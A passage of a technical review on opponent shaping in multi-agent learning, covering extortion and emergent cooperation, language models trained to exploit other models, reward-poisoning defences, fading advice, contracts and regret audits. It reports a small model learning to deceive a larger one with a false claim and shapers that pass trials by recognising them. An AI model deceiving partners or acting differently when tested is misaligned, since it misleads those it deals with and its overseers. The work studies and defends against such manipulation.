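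An honest agent gains little from the principal's payments, because they approach the smallest amount that will change its choice. Dogan and colleagues acknowledge that the agent could do better by choosing as if its rewards were different, and that the principal cannot prevent this when the agent's true rewards are hidden. The guarantee assumes that the agent acts on its real estimates. If A2 consistently behaved as if each pull lost it 1.9 points, the principal's method would fit that behaviour perfectly and settle on a payment of about 1.9.

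### Patience, knowledge, commitment and speed

Patience favours the learner, because every form of pretence here gives up something early for better terms later. Amin and colleagues prove that a seller's strategic regret grows at least in proportion to the buyer's horizon, which is the sum of its discount factors over all rounds. If the buyer doesn't discount at all, the seller loses a fixed share of its potential revenue however long it learns. If the buyer discounts and always values the goods the same, the best pricing rules lose much less, with total regret growing only as $\log\log T$, according to *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders* (2019).

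A shaper can make an impatient learner more honest by reacting slowly. One of the pricing rules of Amin and colleagues cuts the price by about 1% after each rejection when the game lasts 10,000 rounds, so a buyer must reject 70 offers to halve it. Another method is to wait $D$ rounds before using anything the learner does. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) proves that a learner with payoffs between 0 and 1 will then choose an action whose immediate payoff is within

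$$\frac{\gamma^D}{1-\gamma}$$

of the best available. To bring this margin down to 0.05, the shaper has to wait 51 rounds if $\gamma$ is 0.9, but 757 rounds if it is 0.99. Wu, Zhong and Yang (2025), in *Learning to Lead*, use such a delay against an agent that may lie about its private information. Their principal's regret grows only as about $\sqrt T$, even though it sees neither the agent's actions nor its rewards. But the agent must discount the future, and a software agent's developers may be able to make it as patient as they like.

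Each side benefits from knowing the other's payoffs. A learner that knows the shaper gains 2 points from its cooperation can demand 1.9, whereas one that guesses may demand 2.1 and get nothing. A shaper that knows the learner loses 1 point by cooperating can offer 1.1 and ignore any pretence that this is too little. Without prior knowledge of how learners respond, a shaper may never learn good incentives, even if nobody deceives it. *Learning to Incentivize in Repeated Principal-Agent Problems with Adversarial Agent Arrivals* (Liu, Maiti et al., 2025) proves this for a principal that meets several types of agent in an unfavourable order and can't tell them apart.

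Committing first helps a side if the other side adapts. If a shaper commits to offering no more than 1.1 and the learner's developers have trained it to refuse anything below 1.9, both are stuck at −2.

A shaper that adjusts its offers quickly finds the right reward for an honest learner sooner, but it also rewards a dishonest one sooner. A learner that is still estimating which actions are rewarded can itself be exploited, since a shaper can reward an action until its average reward looks good and then stop, as in *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026). The advantage therefore tends to go to the side that understands how the other learns and can wait for it to learn.

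## When self-interested shapers end up cooperating

In the cases so far, the side that understands how the other learns has usually had the advantage. When both sides try to shape each other, they sometimes end up cooperating. Pairs of LOLA agents and pairs of M-FOS agents reached cooperation through play, and pairs of LIO agents reached it through payments, although each agent pursued its own reward. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi et al., 2024) proposes that this happens because two agents that try to extort each other push each other towards cooperation. This explanation also helps predict when cooperation will fail.

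### How mutual extortion can lead to cooperation

The argument begins with a learning-aware agent playing against a naive learner. The learning-aware agent accounts for how its actions change the other agent's learning. If it always defects, the naive learner learns to defect too, and both get the mutual-defection payoff $P$. The learning-aware agent earns more by extortion, so playing against naive learners leads it away from always defecting.

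Now suppose that two extortioners meet, each with an extortion factor of $\chi$. If $x$ and $y$ are their average gains over $P$, each player's strategy enforces one of these relations:

$$x = \chi y, \qquad y = \chi x.$$

Since $\chi$ is greater than 1, both gains must be zero. But either player can earn more by cooperating more often if the other's strategy stays fixed, because that strategy rewards cooperation. When both players update, they become more cooperative and their strategies become less extortionate.

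Meulemans and colleagues concluded that cooperation emerges when agents train in a mixed population of naive learners and learning-aware agents, because an agent needs both kinds of partner. An agent that meets only naive learners has no reason to stop extorting them. But if all its partners are learning-aware, it never sees one learn in response to its play, so it doesn't find out that rewarding cooperation works.

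Extortion is only roughly the best reply to a naive learner, since the shaper that Garcia Segura and colleagues trained earned more than an extortioner could. But that shaper also had to cooperate at first, so naive partners still gave it a reason to stop always defecting.

### Training with naive and learning-aware partners

Meulemans and colleagues first tested the argument in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where each player gets 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, and a lone defector gets 2 while the other player gets −1. The agents remembered only the last round, so the researchers could calculate expected payoffs exactly. Agents trained against naive learners learned strategies close to Press and Dyson's extortion formula, even if they started by always defecting. When two of these extortioners then trained against each other, they became cooperative. Over 32 runs, groups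 that mixed naive and learning-aware agents typically learned to cooperate, while groups of only learning-aware agents remained in mutual defection.

The calculations also show that mutual defection is not an equilibrium in a mixed group. If everyone defects, the only change that helps an agent is to cooperate sometimes after a round in which it defected and its partner cooperated. This rewards naive learners for trying cooperation. Tit-for-tat isn't an equilibrium either, because an agent can shape naive learners faster by departing from it slightly. Agents that do so still cooperate fully with each other.

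The same reasoning explains why two LOLA agents cooperated when each looked a few updates ahead but defected when they looked much further ahead, up to 20 updates. When one of these far-sighted agents was frozen and a naive learner was trained against it, the agent extorted the learner. Each LOLA agent had been preparing for an imagined naive learner, which after 20 simulated updates no longer resembled its real partner. Both were demanding a larger share from a partner that was doing the same. Adding an ordinary update against the partner's current policy improved the results.

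For agents that can't see their partners' parameters, Meulemans and colleagues designed a learning rule called COALA-PG. Each agent remembers several episodes, so it can see its partner's behaviour change. The naive partner plays $B$ games in parallel and averages its update over all of them. One move therefore has only a small effect on the update, but the update affects later episodes in every game. COALA-PG credits a move in game $b$ with

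$$\frac1B R_b^{\text{now}} + \frac1B\sum_{b'=1}^{B} R_{b'}^{\text{later}},$$

where $R_b^{\text{now}}$ is the agent's remaining reward in the current episode and $R_{b'}^{\text{later}}$ is its reward in later episodes of game $b'$. The M-FOS rule they used for comparison omits the first $1/B$. With 16 parallel games, it gave the current episode 16 times too much weight, and the agents learned little about shaping.

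In the main experiment, each pairing lasted 20 episodes of 10 rounds, and three-quarters of partners were naive. COALA-PG agents cooperated with each other and extorted naive learners, although they had to infer each partner's type from its behaviour. In a separate test with only naive partners, COALA-PG agents defected little at first and more towards the end, once the learner had become cooperative. Agents trained with the M-FOS rule ended in mutual defection. When COALA-PG and M-FOS agents trained together, both earned about 0.85 a round, so cooperation didn't require a shared rule.

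Another experiment used a small version of the Cleanup game in which players could briefly freeze each other with a "zap". COALA-PG agents got naive partners to do more of the cleaning and zap less. The naive agents still earned more than they did with agents trained by the comparison methods. When COALA-PG agents played each other, they shared the cleaning more evenly and zapped less than pairs trained by those methods.

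### Agents that adapt within an episode

In these experiments, agents were either naive learners, which updated often, or learning-aware agents, which updated slowly. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) argued that one agent can fill both roles. A neural network with memory can adapt to a partner during an episode without changing its parameters (in-context learning). It then resembles a naive learner within an episode and a learning-aware agent across episodes, as its parameters change.

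Their agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma of 100 rounds with the same payoffs. Each agent played half its episodes against another learning agent and half against random fixed strategies. A fixed strategy consisted of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible result of the previous round. The learning agents were not told who their partner was.

The researchers trained agents with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning method, and with their own method, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI). PPI trains a model to predict how a game will continue, simulates 15 rounds ahead and favours moves that lead to higher reward. The agents learned to cooperate with each other under both algorithms, and the researchers repeated the experiment with ten random seeds.

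The fixed strategies never learn, so an agent can't shape them, but they give it a reason to identify its partner and adapt. Without fixed strategies among their partners, the agents ended in mutual defection. They also did so when the researchers told each agent at the start which fixed strategy it faced, or that its partner was another learning agent. An agent with this information can use a separate policy against other learning agents and no longer needs to adapt to them during the episode, so its partner gains nothing by trying to shape it.

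When Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies from PPI's training, they also replaced the games used to pretrain its model with sequences of random moves, so either change could have affected the result. The A2C comparison is better evidence that the partners mattered, because it changed only the partners and gave the same result.

The researchers then tested the mechanism in stages, first training PPI agents only against fixed strategies. These agents learned to find the best reply to each strategy within an episode. Next, the researchers froze one agent's parameters and trained a new agent against it. The frozen agent still adapted during each episode, and the new one learned to extort it. Finally, they trained two of these extortioners against each other. Each made the other more cooperative within the episode, and parameter updates then made both more cooperative in later episodes.

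The staged results were less stable with A2C. The A2C extortioner earned about 1.25 a round from the frozen agent, while the PPI extortioner earned about 0.9. With these payoffs, a partner can earn at most 0.5 when the extortioner earns 1.25. The researchers took the irregular play as a sign that the A2C agent had learned a complex adversarial strategy. When two A2C extortioners trained against each other, they moved towards cooperation, but with some seeds they later collapsed into mutual defection.

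Several researchers worked on both this study and that of Meulemans and colleagues, so it isn't an independent replication. Other shapers may succeed with copies of themselves for a different reason. DUOS, for example, ranked first in self-play among the methods Lee and colleagues compared, but they had trained it in self-play to maximise the average of both players' payoffs, so its result can't show that purely self-interested shapers learn to cooperate.

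### Language models that learn to reciprocate

Language models often start out fairly cooperative. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning removes this tendency. They trained small open models from several families in three two-player games, each lasting ten rounds:

- A Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, in which the moves were called A and B to make the game harder to recognise.
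- Split No-Comm, in which players divide hats, books and balls. Each player sees what the items are worth to both of them.
- Trust-and-Split, in which players divide 10 coins. Each privately draws rock, paper or scissors, and the coins are worth 10 each to the winner and 1 each to the loser. Each player sends one message before both state how many coins they want.

If the players claim more items than are available, they share them in proportion to their claims. A player that always claims everything therefore gets at least half. Both players do better over time if they leave each item to whoever values it more.

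Every model family became greedy in all three games. In Trust-and-Split, the models told the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins. The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter model against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open-weight model from OpenAI. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to exploit the larger one. It sometimes claimed that scissors beats rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. In a single run, another agent learned to exploit GPT-5 nano, a closed model, after about 150 steps and roughly $300 in access fees. Both OpenAI models used low reasoning effort, so stronger models that reason for longer might resist better.

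Piche and colleagues then adapted Advantage Alignment, a shaping method that Juan Duque and colleagues had developed for small neural networks. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out for a player than that player's average result in the same situation. Ordinary training reinforces actions with a high advantage for the agent itself. Advantage Alignment reinforces player 1's action at step $t$ according to

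$$A_t^1 + \beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A_k^1\Big)A_t^2,$$

where $A^1$ and $A^2$ are the two players' advantages and $\beta$ sets the strength of the added term. The sum in brackets measures how well recent play has gone for player 1.

Suppose $\beta$ is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and a generous action has an advantage of −1 for player 1 and 2 for player 2. If the sum is 2, the total is $-1 + 0.9 \times 2 \times 2 = 2.6$, so training makes the action more likely. If the sum is −2, the total is −4.6, so training makes it less likely. Player 1 therefore learns to be generous when recent play has gone well for it and to stop when it has gone badly, much like tit-for-tat.

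In the researchers' three-seed comparison on the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained this way averaged 2.96 of the 3 points available from mutual cooperation. The table gives average payoffs per round in the other games over eight seeds, with the first player's payoff listed first.

| Players | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
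| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Cooperator and greedy | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 134, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |

An agent can guarantee itself 82.5 in Split No-Comm and 27.5 in Trust-and-Split by claiming everything. Against greedy partners, Advantage Alignment agents fell slightly short of these payoffs, probably because they had to lose something before they could detect greed. The cooperators lost much more. In Trust-and-Split, they had trained to maximise the sum of both players' rewards, which left them open to exploitation by a partner that didn't share that objective.

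Advantage Alignment did not work every time. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight runs became greedy. If those two earned 27.5, the other six averaged about 46 out of a possible 50. The method also failed on another model, Olmo 3, with the same training settings. In all three runs, the model's output became malformed after about 400 steps. When $\beta$ was too high, agents could increase the added term by doing badly themselves, because a negative sum multiplied by a negative advantage for the partner gives a positive number.

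In training, agents played against stored earlier versions of themselves as well as the current one. When Piche and colleagues kept these partners but set $\beta$ to 0, all three runs became greedy. Varied partners alone therefore weren't enough to produce cooperation here, perhaps because earlier versions of one agent are much more alike than the random strategies Weis and colleagues used.

During training, Advantage Alignment also needs the partner's advantages, which depend on the partner's rewards. A developer training both agents can supply this information, but a competitor might refuse to share it or report it falsely. The agent no longer needs it after training.

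### Unequal speed and unequal knowledge

Mutual extortion works only if each agent can influence the other's learning. If one agent updates much more slowly, it can observe the other's entire learning process while hardly changing itself. Meulemans and colleagues expect a COALA-PG agent to extort a LOLA agent for this reason, but they did not test this because they considered the experiment unfair to LOLA. The faster agent would be in a naive learner's position even though it was trying to shape its partner.

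Differences in speed can also help cooperation, at least in large populations. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) simulated 2,500 agents that all played each other and changed their strategies to increase their own payoffs, without trying to shape each other's learning. Cooperating lowered an agent's payoff by $c$ and raised its partner's by $b$. Each agent had one probability of cooperating after its partner cooperated and another after its partner defected. The first minus the second, $r$, measured how strongly the agent reciprocated. One more act of cooperation brings an agent $br$ back on average, where $r$ is its partner's, so it increases the agent's payoff only if $r$ is greater than $c/b$, which was 1/2 in the main simulations.

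When all agents learned at the same rate, the population ended up always defecting. With rates spread between 0.01 and 0.39 around the same average, it settled on generous tit-for-tat, which nearly always returns cooperation and forgives about half of all defections. In both cases, the agents first stopped forgiving defections. When learning rates varied, the slow learners still returned cooperation at that point, so the others did better by cooperating again.

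Two agents on their own may do better if they learn at similar speeds. In *An analytical model of active inference in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), cooperation was generally more likely when their learning rates were close, though the pattern was complicated. Wolfe and Plotkin's results therefore don't show that a single fast learner is safe with a single slow one.

Knowing more about an opponent can also prevent cooperation, as it did when Weis and colleagues told agents whom they faced. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) reports a similar effect among agents that could choose their partners, but gives a different reason. Cooperative agents had to learn how to treat many individuals to avoid being exploited, while a defector could profit once it had learned to defect against one.

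Naive learners don't keep cooperating even when they fully know each other's policies. The agents in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) could simulate each other's choices and began with policies that cooperated. Cooperation between naive learners started to decline after a few hundred updates, while cooperation between LOLA agents remained stable for 1,000 updates. Both players had the same information in all these experiments. If only one can observe how the other learns, the pair is closer to a shaper and a naive learner, and extortion is the more likely result.

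### Partners that do not adapt

In the staged experiment of Weis and colleagues, extortion turned into cooperation only when both agents' parameters could change. When one agent was frozen, the other extorted it. A deployed language model may be in the frozen agent's position, because its developers often freeze its parameters while it still adapts to what it reads. But the frozen agent had trained only against fixed strategies, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent that had completed mixed-pool training would be as vulnerable.

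Cooperation in training and protection from a new partner therefore need to be tested separately. Piche and colleagues tested protection by freezing their Advantage Alignment agents in Trust-and-Split and training new agents against them with ordinary reinforcement learning. Over eight seeds, the new agents learned to cooperate and did not gain the kind of advantage a similar agent had gained over GPT-OSS-120B. This is better evidence of protection than two trained agents cooperating with each other, but the researchers offer no worst-case guarantee, and a more capable learner might find a weakness that these agents missed.

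Some partners never adapt. The cooperators in the table received less than the Advantage Alignment agents, but more than their fallback payoffs. A partner that always defects can't be shaped, and an agent's best response is to stop cooperating. A no-regret rule would lead the agent to defect against every partner, so it would also prevent cooperation through mutual shaping.

A partner with a fixed strategy can sometimes make cooperation more stable. In *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026), agents judged their partner's intentions from its moves, some of which went wrong by accident. When two such agents played each other, one might retaliate against an accident. The other then correctly detected hostility and retaliated too, and both could remain hostile. A tit-for-tat partner made this less likely because its strategy didn't depend on judging intentions.

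### Larger groups

Meulemans and colleagues trained their agents in groups, but the agents played in pairs. When several agents play one game together, more shapers may make things worse. *Leading the Pack* (2023) reports that in a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players, total welfare was highest when about a third of the players were shapers. In Snowdrift, where only one player has to cooperate, additional shapers helped by coordinating which naive learner they would exploit. They did not help in the Stag Hunt or in another game that needed a majority to cooperate.

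Reciprocity is also harder to direct in a group. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* uses a version of Advantage Alignment that sums the other players' advantages and multiplies the total by the same measure of the agent's recent success. If one player out of five causes a loss, the added term discourages actions that help any of the five, because it doesn't identify who was responsible. An agent with enough memory might still learn to treat them differently.

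Reputation can solve part of this problem. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), ten agents played a donation game, and each judged the others from its own experience and from gossip. They cooperated significantly more than agents trained with LOLA or another shaping method. Removing either source of information reduced cooperation.

### Short encounters

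Agents can shape each other within a single encounter, without meeting the same partner again. In Weis and colleagues' experiment, each encounter lasted 100 rounds, and an agent could identify its partner and respond to it in that time. The encounter has to be long enough for later cooperation to make up for the risk of cooperating first.

Suppose that a share $q$ of strangers play tit-for-tat and the rest always defect. With payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, tit-for-tat earns more on average than always defecting over $n$ rounds only if

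$$q > \frac{1}{n-1}.$$

Tit-for-tat does better than always defecting in an encounter of 100 rounds if slightly more than 1% of strangers also play it. With 10 rounds, more than 11% must play it. With two rounds, tit-for-tat can't do better even if every stranger plays it. In a single round, neither player can respond to the other's move, so defecting is always better.

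## Tests, limits and contracts that protect the learner

Agents that shape each other can end up cooperating, but only if both are still learning. A learner that can't count on this needs other protection. It can limit how long a signal lasts, compare its results with what it would earn alone, account for possible tampering with its rewards, insist on a contract, or search its own records for signs of manipulation.

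### Advice that fades out

Potential-based shaping protects the learner's best policy by restricting the form of the added rewards. A method from 2015, dynamic potential-based advice, tried to remove this restriction by learning a potential from any advice. Paniz Behboudian and colleagues found in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that bad advice could still change the best policy, because the method corrected for the potential's initial value even though the potential kept changing during training. When they fixed this flaw, good advice no longer sped up learning.

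Their alternative, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), keeps the advice out of the learner's reward. The learner maintains two sets of action values, $Q$ from its own reward and $A$ from the advice. In episode $e$, it favours the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + \xi_e A(s,a), \qquad \xi_e = \max\!\Big(0,\; 1-\frac{e-1}{C}\Big).$$

The weight $\xi_e$ starts at 1 and falls by $1/C$ after each episode until it reaches zero.

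Suppose the learner values going left at 0.6 and going right at 0.4, and the advice adds 0.5 for going right. If these estimates stay the same and $C$ is 50, the learner follows the advice for about 30 episodes and goes left from episode 32. An adviser could keep the learner going right through episode 50 by making its advice a hundred times stronger, but in episode 51 the advice has zero weight, however strong it is.

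The researchers tested bad advice in a grid of four squares, where the adviser gave 1 point for each move away from the goal. Learners using the 2015 method never settled on the shortest route, even when they explored more, but PIES learners did. With good advice, PIES learners improved faster than unaided ones, slightly in the small grid and more clearly in a 20-by-20 grid and a pole-balancing task. The researchers tested only good advice in the two harder tasks, so the evidence that PIES protects learners from bad advice comes only from the four-square grid.

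PIES passes the policy test once the weight reaches zero, provided the learner keeps exploring long enough afterwards. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* notes that the weight should reach zero early enough in training for the learner to recover from harmful advice. A learner whose training ends before it recovers can fail the fallback test.

The right fading speed depends on the quality of the advice, which the learner doesn't know. In the four-square grid, the researchers set $C$ to 5 for bad advice and 50 for good. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that a fixed schedule can waste effort on bad advice and make too little use of good advice. A learner could keep advice for longer when it seems to help. But unlike a fixed schedule, this would let a hostile adviser extend its influence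 by giving good advice at first.

The protection also relies on keeping the two sets of values separate. If one neural network computes both, training on the advice can alter the learner's estimates of its own reward, much as irrelevant messages disrupted the learners studied by Lu and colleagues. Fading can't protect the learner from a shaper that influences it through play, because there is no separate signal for the learner to give less weight.

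### Comparison with the fallback payoff

A learner can also keep two separate accounts, one for its own reward plus any payments at the value its principal can collect, and one for everything else the shaper adds. In the room with the lever, each paid pull raises A2's training total by 1, but if the points are worthless to its principal, it lowers the first account by 1. Mguni and colleagues use the same separation in their performance condition.

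The first account doesn't show what the learner would have earned without the signal. To find out, a second copy of the learner can be trained from the same starting point without the signal. A copy of A2 trained this way would stay put and earn 0. Switching the signal off in some episodes is a worse test, because a learner that has already changed its habits will carry them into those episodes. A2 would go on pulling the lever for a while and lose 1 point with or without the signal, which would make the signal look harmless.

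Comparisons of this kind need a lot of data when rewards are noisy. If reward per episode has a standard deviation of 2 points and the signal lowers the average by half a point, the learner needs about 250 episodes with the signal and 250 without it, by a standard calculation, for an 80% chance of detecting the loss. The timing of the comparison also matters, because useful guidance may reduce reward at first, and a learner that judges a tutor too early may dismiss it before the benefits arrive.

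A trial can't distinguish a real tutor from a patient shaper that plans to exploit the learner later, because the shaper can send exactly the same signals during the trial. The language-model shaper that exploited its partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma also cooperated often at first. A shaper that can recognise a trial can pass it without being patient. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) raise a similar objection to testing pricing software on simulated inputs in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*. They cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a case where the conditions that produce bad behaviour stayed hidden from the testers.

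The learner therefore has to keep comparing for as long as it follows the signal, and the number of rounds it averages over matters. Suppose a signal raises the learner's own reward by 1 point a round for 500 rounds and then lowers it by 1 point a round. A learner that stops when its total gain reaches zero will follow the signal for another 500 rounds and lose everything it gained. If it applies the same rule to only the last 50 rounds, it will stop after 25 bad ones and keep 475 points. But short windows are more sensitive to chance, so this learner will also abandon more good signals.

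Either rule keeps the learner near or above its fallback payoff if two conditions hold. The learner must still be able to return to its old behaviour, which a frozen policy can't do, and the shaper must not be able to cause a very large loss in a single round, since the learner can respond only after the loss. The comparison fails the manipulation test because the shaper can still profit by sending good signals first and bad ones later.

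### Limits on altered rewards

Separate accounts don't help if the shaper controls the only channel through which the learner sees its reward. The learner then needs some limit on how far the rewards could have been altered. The simplest limit is a cap on the change to each reward. If no reward differs from the true one by more than $\delta$, the policy that looks best under the altered rewards is at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$ worse than the true best policy, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the learner can lose up to 2 points of discounted return.

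Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the attacker wanted the learner to adopt a particular policy and changed the rewards as little as possible to make that policy look best by a certain margin. They don't assume a cap on the changes. The learner receives the complete table of altered rewards before it chooses a policy. It works out which original tables could have led to the altered one, then picks the policy with the best worst-case return across them.

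For example, a learner might see rewards of 0.6 for action A, 0.4 for B and −2 for C, and know that anyone tampering with them would have aimed for a margin of 0.2. Since B is exactly 0.2 below A, someone may have raised A and lowered B by equal amounts. C is too far below A for anyone to have needed to change it. The true rewards are therefore $0.6-x$ for A, $0.4+x$ for B and −2 for C, where $x$ could be zero or any positive number.

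| | A always | B always | A and B equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tampering ($x=0$) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Some tampering ($x=0.6$) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Heavy tampering ($x=3$) | −2.4 | 3.4 | 0.5 |

The learner can guarantee itself 0.5 whatever $x$ is by splitting its choices evenly, and no other mixture guarantees more. Always choosing A looks best, but the learner's payoff then has no lower limit.

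Banihashem and colleagues prove that the defended policy's true return is always at least its return under the altered rewards. The learner can calculate the return under the altered rewards, so if that exceeds the fallback payoff, the learner knows that the defence will pass the fallback test. The defence fails the policy test because the even mixture is not the best policy in any row of the table. It also doesn't always beat obedience, since in some environments the defended policy does worse under some true rewards than the policy the attacker wanted.

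In a four-state chain, the defended policy scored 0.03, the undefended policy −0.42 and the best policy 0.34. (The paper's caption appears to swap the undefended policy's scores under the true and altered rewards.) The defence also helped considerably in a nine-state navigation task and an 18-state grid, provided the learner assumed a large enough margin. Random noise added after the tampering weakened the defence by hiding some of the actions that trailed by exactly the margin.

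If the learner underestimates the margin, it gets no protection. In the example, an attacker that used a margin of 0.3 would leave no action trailing by 0.2 or less, and the learner would conclude that nobody had changed anything. A shaper that knows the defence could therefore get around it by altering the rewards more, although Banihashem and colleagues note that this also puts a greater burden on the shaper. Assuming a very large margin has a drawback too, because the learner in the example gives up 0.1 for nothing when nobody has tampered. The method requires a full table of states and actions, so it doesn't yet apply to large neural networks.

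### Contracts that the learner can refuse

LIO's recipients could neither refuse a payment nor hold the payer to it. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) gives agents both powers. Before play starts, one agent proposes a contract that sets how much reward the agents will transfer to each other in each situation, and it may include a fee for signing. The contract takes effect only if every agent accepts it. Otherwise, they play the original game. Agents can still choose any action under the contract, but the transfers follow automatically.

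Their example is the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of −1, −3, 0 and −2, and a contract under which a defector pays the other player 1.5. The last column adds a signing fee of 0.9 that the learner pays the shaper. The shaper's payoff comes first.

| | No contract | Fine of 1.5 | Fine of 1.5 and signing fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1, −1 | −1, −1 | −0.1, −1.9 |
| Only the shaper cooperates | −3, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 | −0.6, −2.4 |
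| Only the learner cooperates | 0, −3 | −1.5, −1.5 | −0.6, −2.4 |
| Both defect | −2, −2 | −2, −2 | −1.1, −2.9 |

With the fine in place, each player does better by cooperating, no matter what the other does. Any fine above 1 would have this effect. The learner should accept the contract even with the signing fee, because refusing leads to mutual defection and a payoff of −2.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that, with contracts, self-interested agents will always reach the highest possible total reward. The theorem covers every subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning one in which no agent relies on a threat that it wouldn't want to carry out. It also makes several assumptions:

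- Only one agent can propose contracts.
- Everyone can see the full state of the game, and the contract can depend on every agent's actions. If the next state always reveals who deviated from the plan, the contract needs to mention only states.
- The agents can write contracts with large enough transfers to deter any deviation.

The proof relies on the other agents rejecting any contract that leaves them worse off than no contract. The proposer can therefore get at most the total reward minus what the others would earn without a contract. It can reach this limit by fining every departure from the best joint plan and collecting the others' gains as signing fees. Since the proposer keeps the whole surplus, it wants the total reward to be as large as possible.

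The learner only narrowly passes the fallback test, because the signing fee in the table could rise to almost 1, leaving it with barely more than −2. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that a system designer could limit the transfers where fairness matters, though this may lower the total payoff. Here, a ban on signing fees would give both players −1. The learner's position is worse still if the shaper can first lower the learner's payoff for refusing the contract. If that payoff fell to −5, the learner would accept almost any terms that gave it more.

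Letting both sides propose contracts doesn't solve the problem, because the theorem then fails. The researchers describe a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which the right to propose depends on earlier moves, and the players agree on a contract worth a total of −3 a round instead of −2. An agent may accept or offer a poor contract now to improve its bargaining position later.

#### What contracts achieved in training

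The researchers trained groups of two, four and eight agents in five main games, with one adjustable number in each contract. Under the contract in Cleanup, an agent received up to 0.2 for each piece of waste it removed. In Harvest, an agent paid a fine for picking an apple with few other apples nearby. In a traffic game, cars approached a merge ahead of an ambulance. The ambulance lost 100 points for every step of delay, while each car lost 1, and the ambulance could pay the cars to stay behind it. The other two games were the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game of contributions to a public good.

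Contracts produced the highest total in the Prisoner's Dilemma for all three group sizes. Ordinary training with contracts did poorly in Cleanup with four or eight agents, probably because agents had to judge contracts before they had learned how to behave under them. The researchers therefore trained agents first under random contracts, then froze their play and taught them which contracts to propose and accept. With this method, contracts matched or beat a single controller trained to maximise the total in nearly all the harder cases. The exception was two-agent Harvest, where the agents had so much room that they hardly competed. In the public-good game, the single controller did better. Each result is an average of five runs.

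These results are weaker evidence that contracts protect the learner. The researchers report the total reward, not how the agents divided it. When the agents were learning which contracts to accept, only two randomly chosen agents besides the proposer voted on each contract, so in a group of eight, five had no vote. Language models also benefited from contracts in the 2026 experiments by Tewolde and colleagues.

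#### Enforcement and records

No agent in these experiments could break a contract, because the environment changed the rewards directly. Outside a simulation, someone has to collect the fine, and collection may fail. The expected fine in the example still has to exceed 1, so a fine of 1.5 works only if it is collected more than two-thirds of the time. A fine of 5 would work at any collection rate above 20%.

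Larger fines make false accusations more harmful to the learner. Suppose the fine is 5 points and the shaper keeps the only record of who defected. If the shaper falsely reports a defection in more than 20% of rounds, a learner that always cooperates averages below −2 points per round, even without a signing fee. Both sides therefore need access to the same record, or a neutral party has to keep it.

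A contract is meant to change the learner's best policy, so it fails the policy test, as any effective payment does. But it can prevent some manipulation. If A1 had signed a contract to pay 1.1 for every pull, it couldn't have reduced the payment as A2 stopped experimenting, or stopped paying once A2's developers froze its policy. The protection ends when the contract does, so a series of short contracts would bring back the ratchet effect.

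### Regret audits

A learner can also look for manipulation after the fact. If its swap regret is low, the shaper can't have gained much by varying its play. Hartline, Long and Zhang developed a way to estimate this regret from records to help regulate sellers' pricing algorithms, which can learn to keep prices high without communicating. American courts generally require evidence of an explicit agreement before they find illegal collusion. The researchers proposed that, rather than look for an agreement, regulators should check whether each seller's prices were close to the best response to its market.

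A seller's record shows how many units it sold at the price it posted, but not how many it would have sold at other prices. The original audit solves this by requiring the seller to choose prices at random, with some chance of every price, and to record the probabilities. The auditor then gives more weight to sales at prices the seller rarely tried, so each sale at a price posted in 1% of rounds counts 100 times. On average, this gives the right sales figure for every price, so the auditor can calculate what the seller would have gained by replacing each price with another.

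*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops the requirement that sellers try every price, because it fails competitive sellers that have good reasons to avoid some prices. For prices the seller never posted, the auditor assumes the sales that would make the seller's regret as high as the data allow. The seller passes if its regret is still low under that assumption.

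#### How a high price can pass

The audit can miss high prices because the regulator doesn't know the seller's costs. A seller passes if its regret is low for at least one cost within a permitted range. Hartline and colleagues describe a market in which two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2 per unit, and each buyer values each product at a random number between 0 and 1. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55, but the sellers could earn more in total by charging about 0.60 and 0.66.

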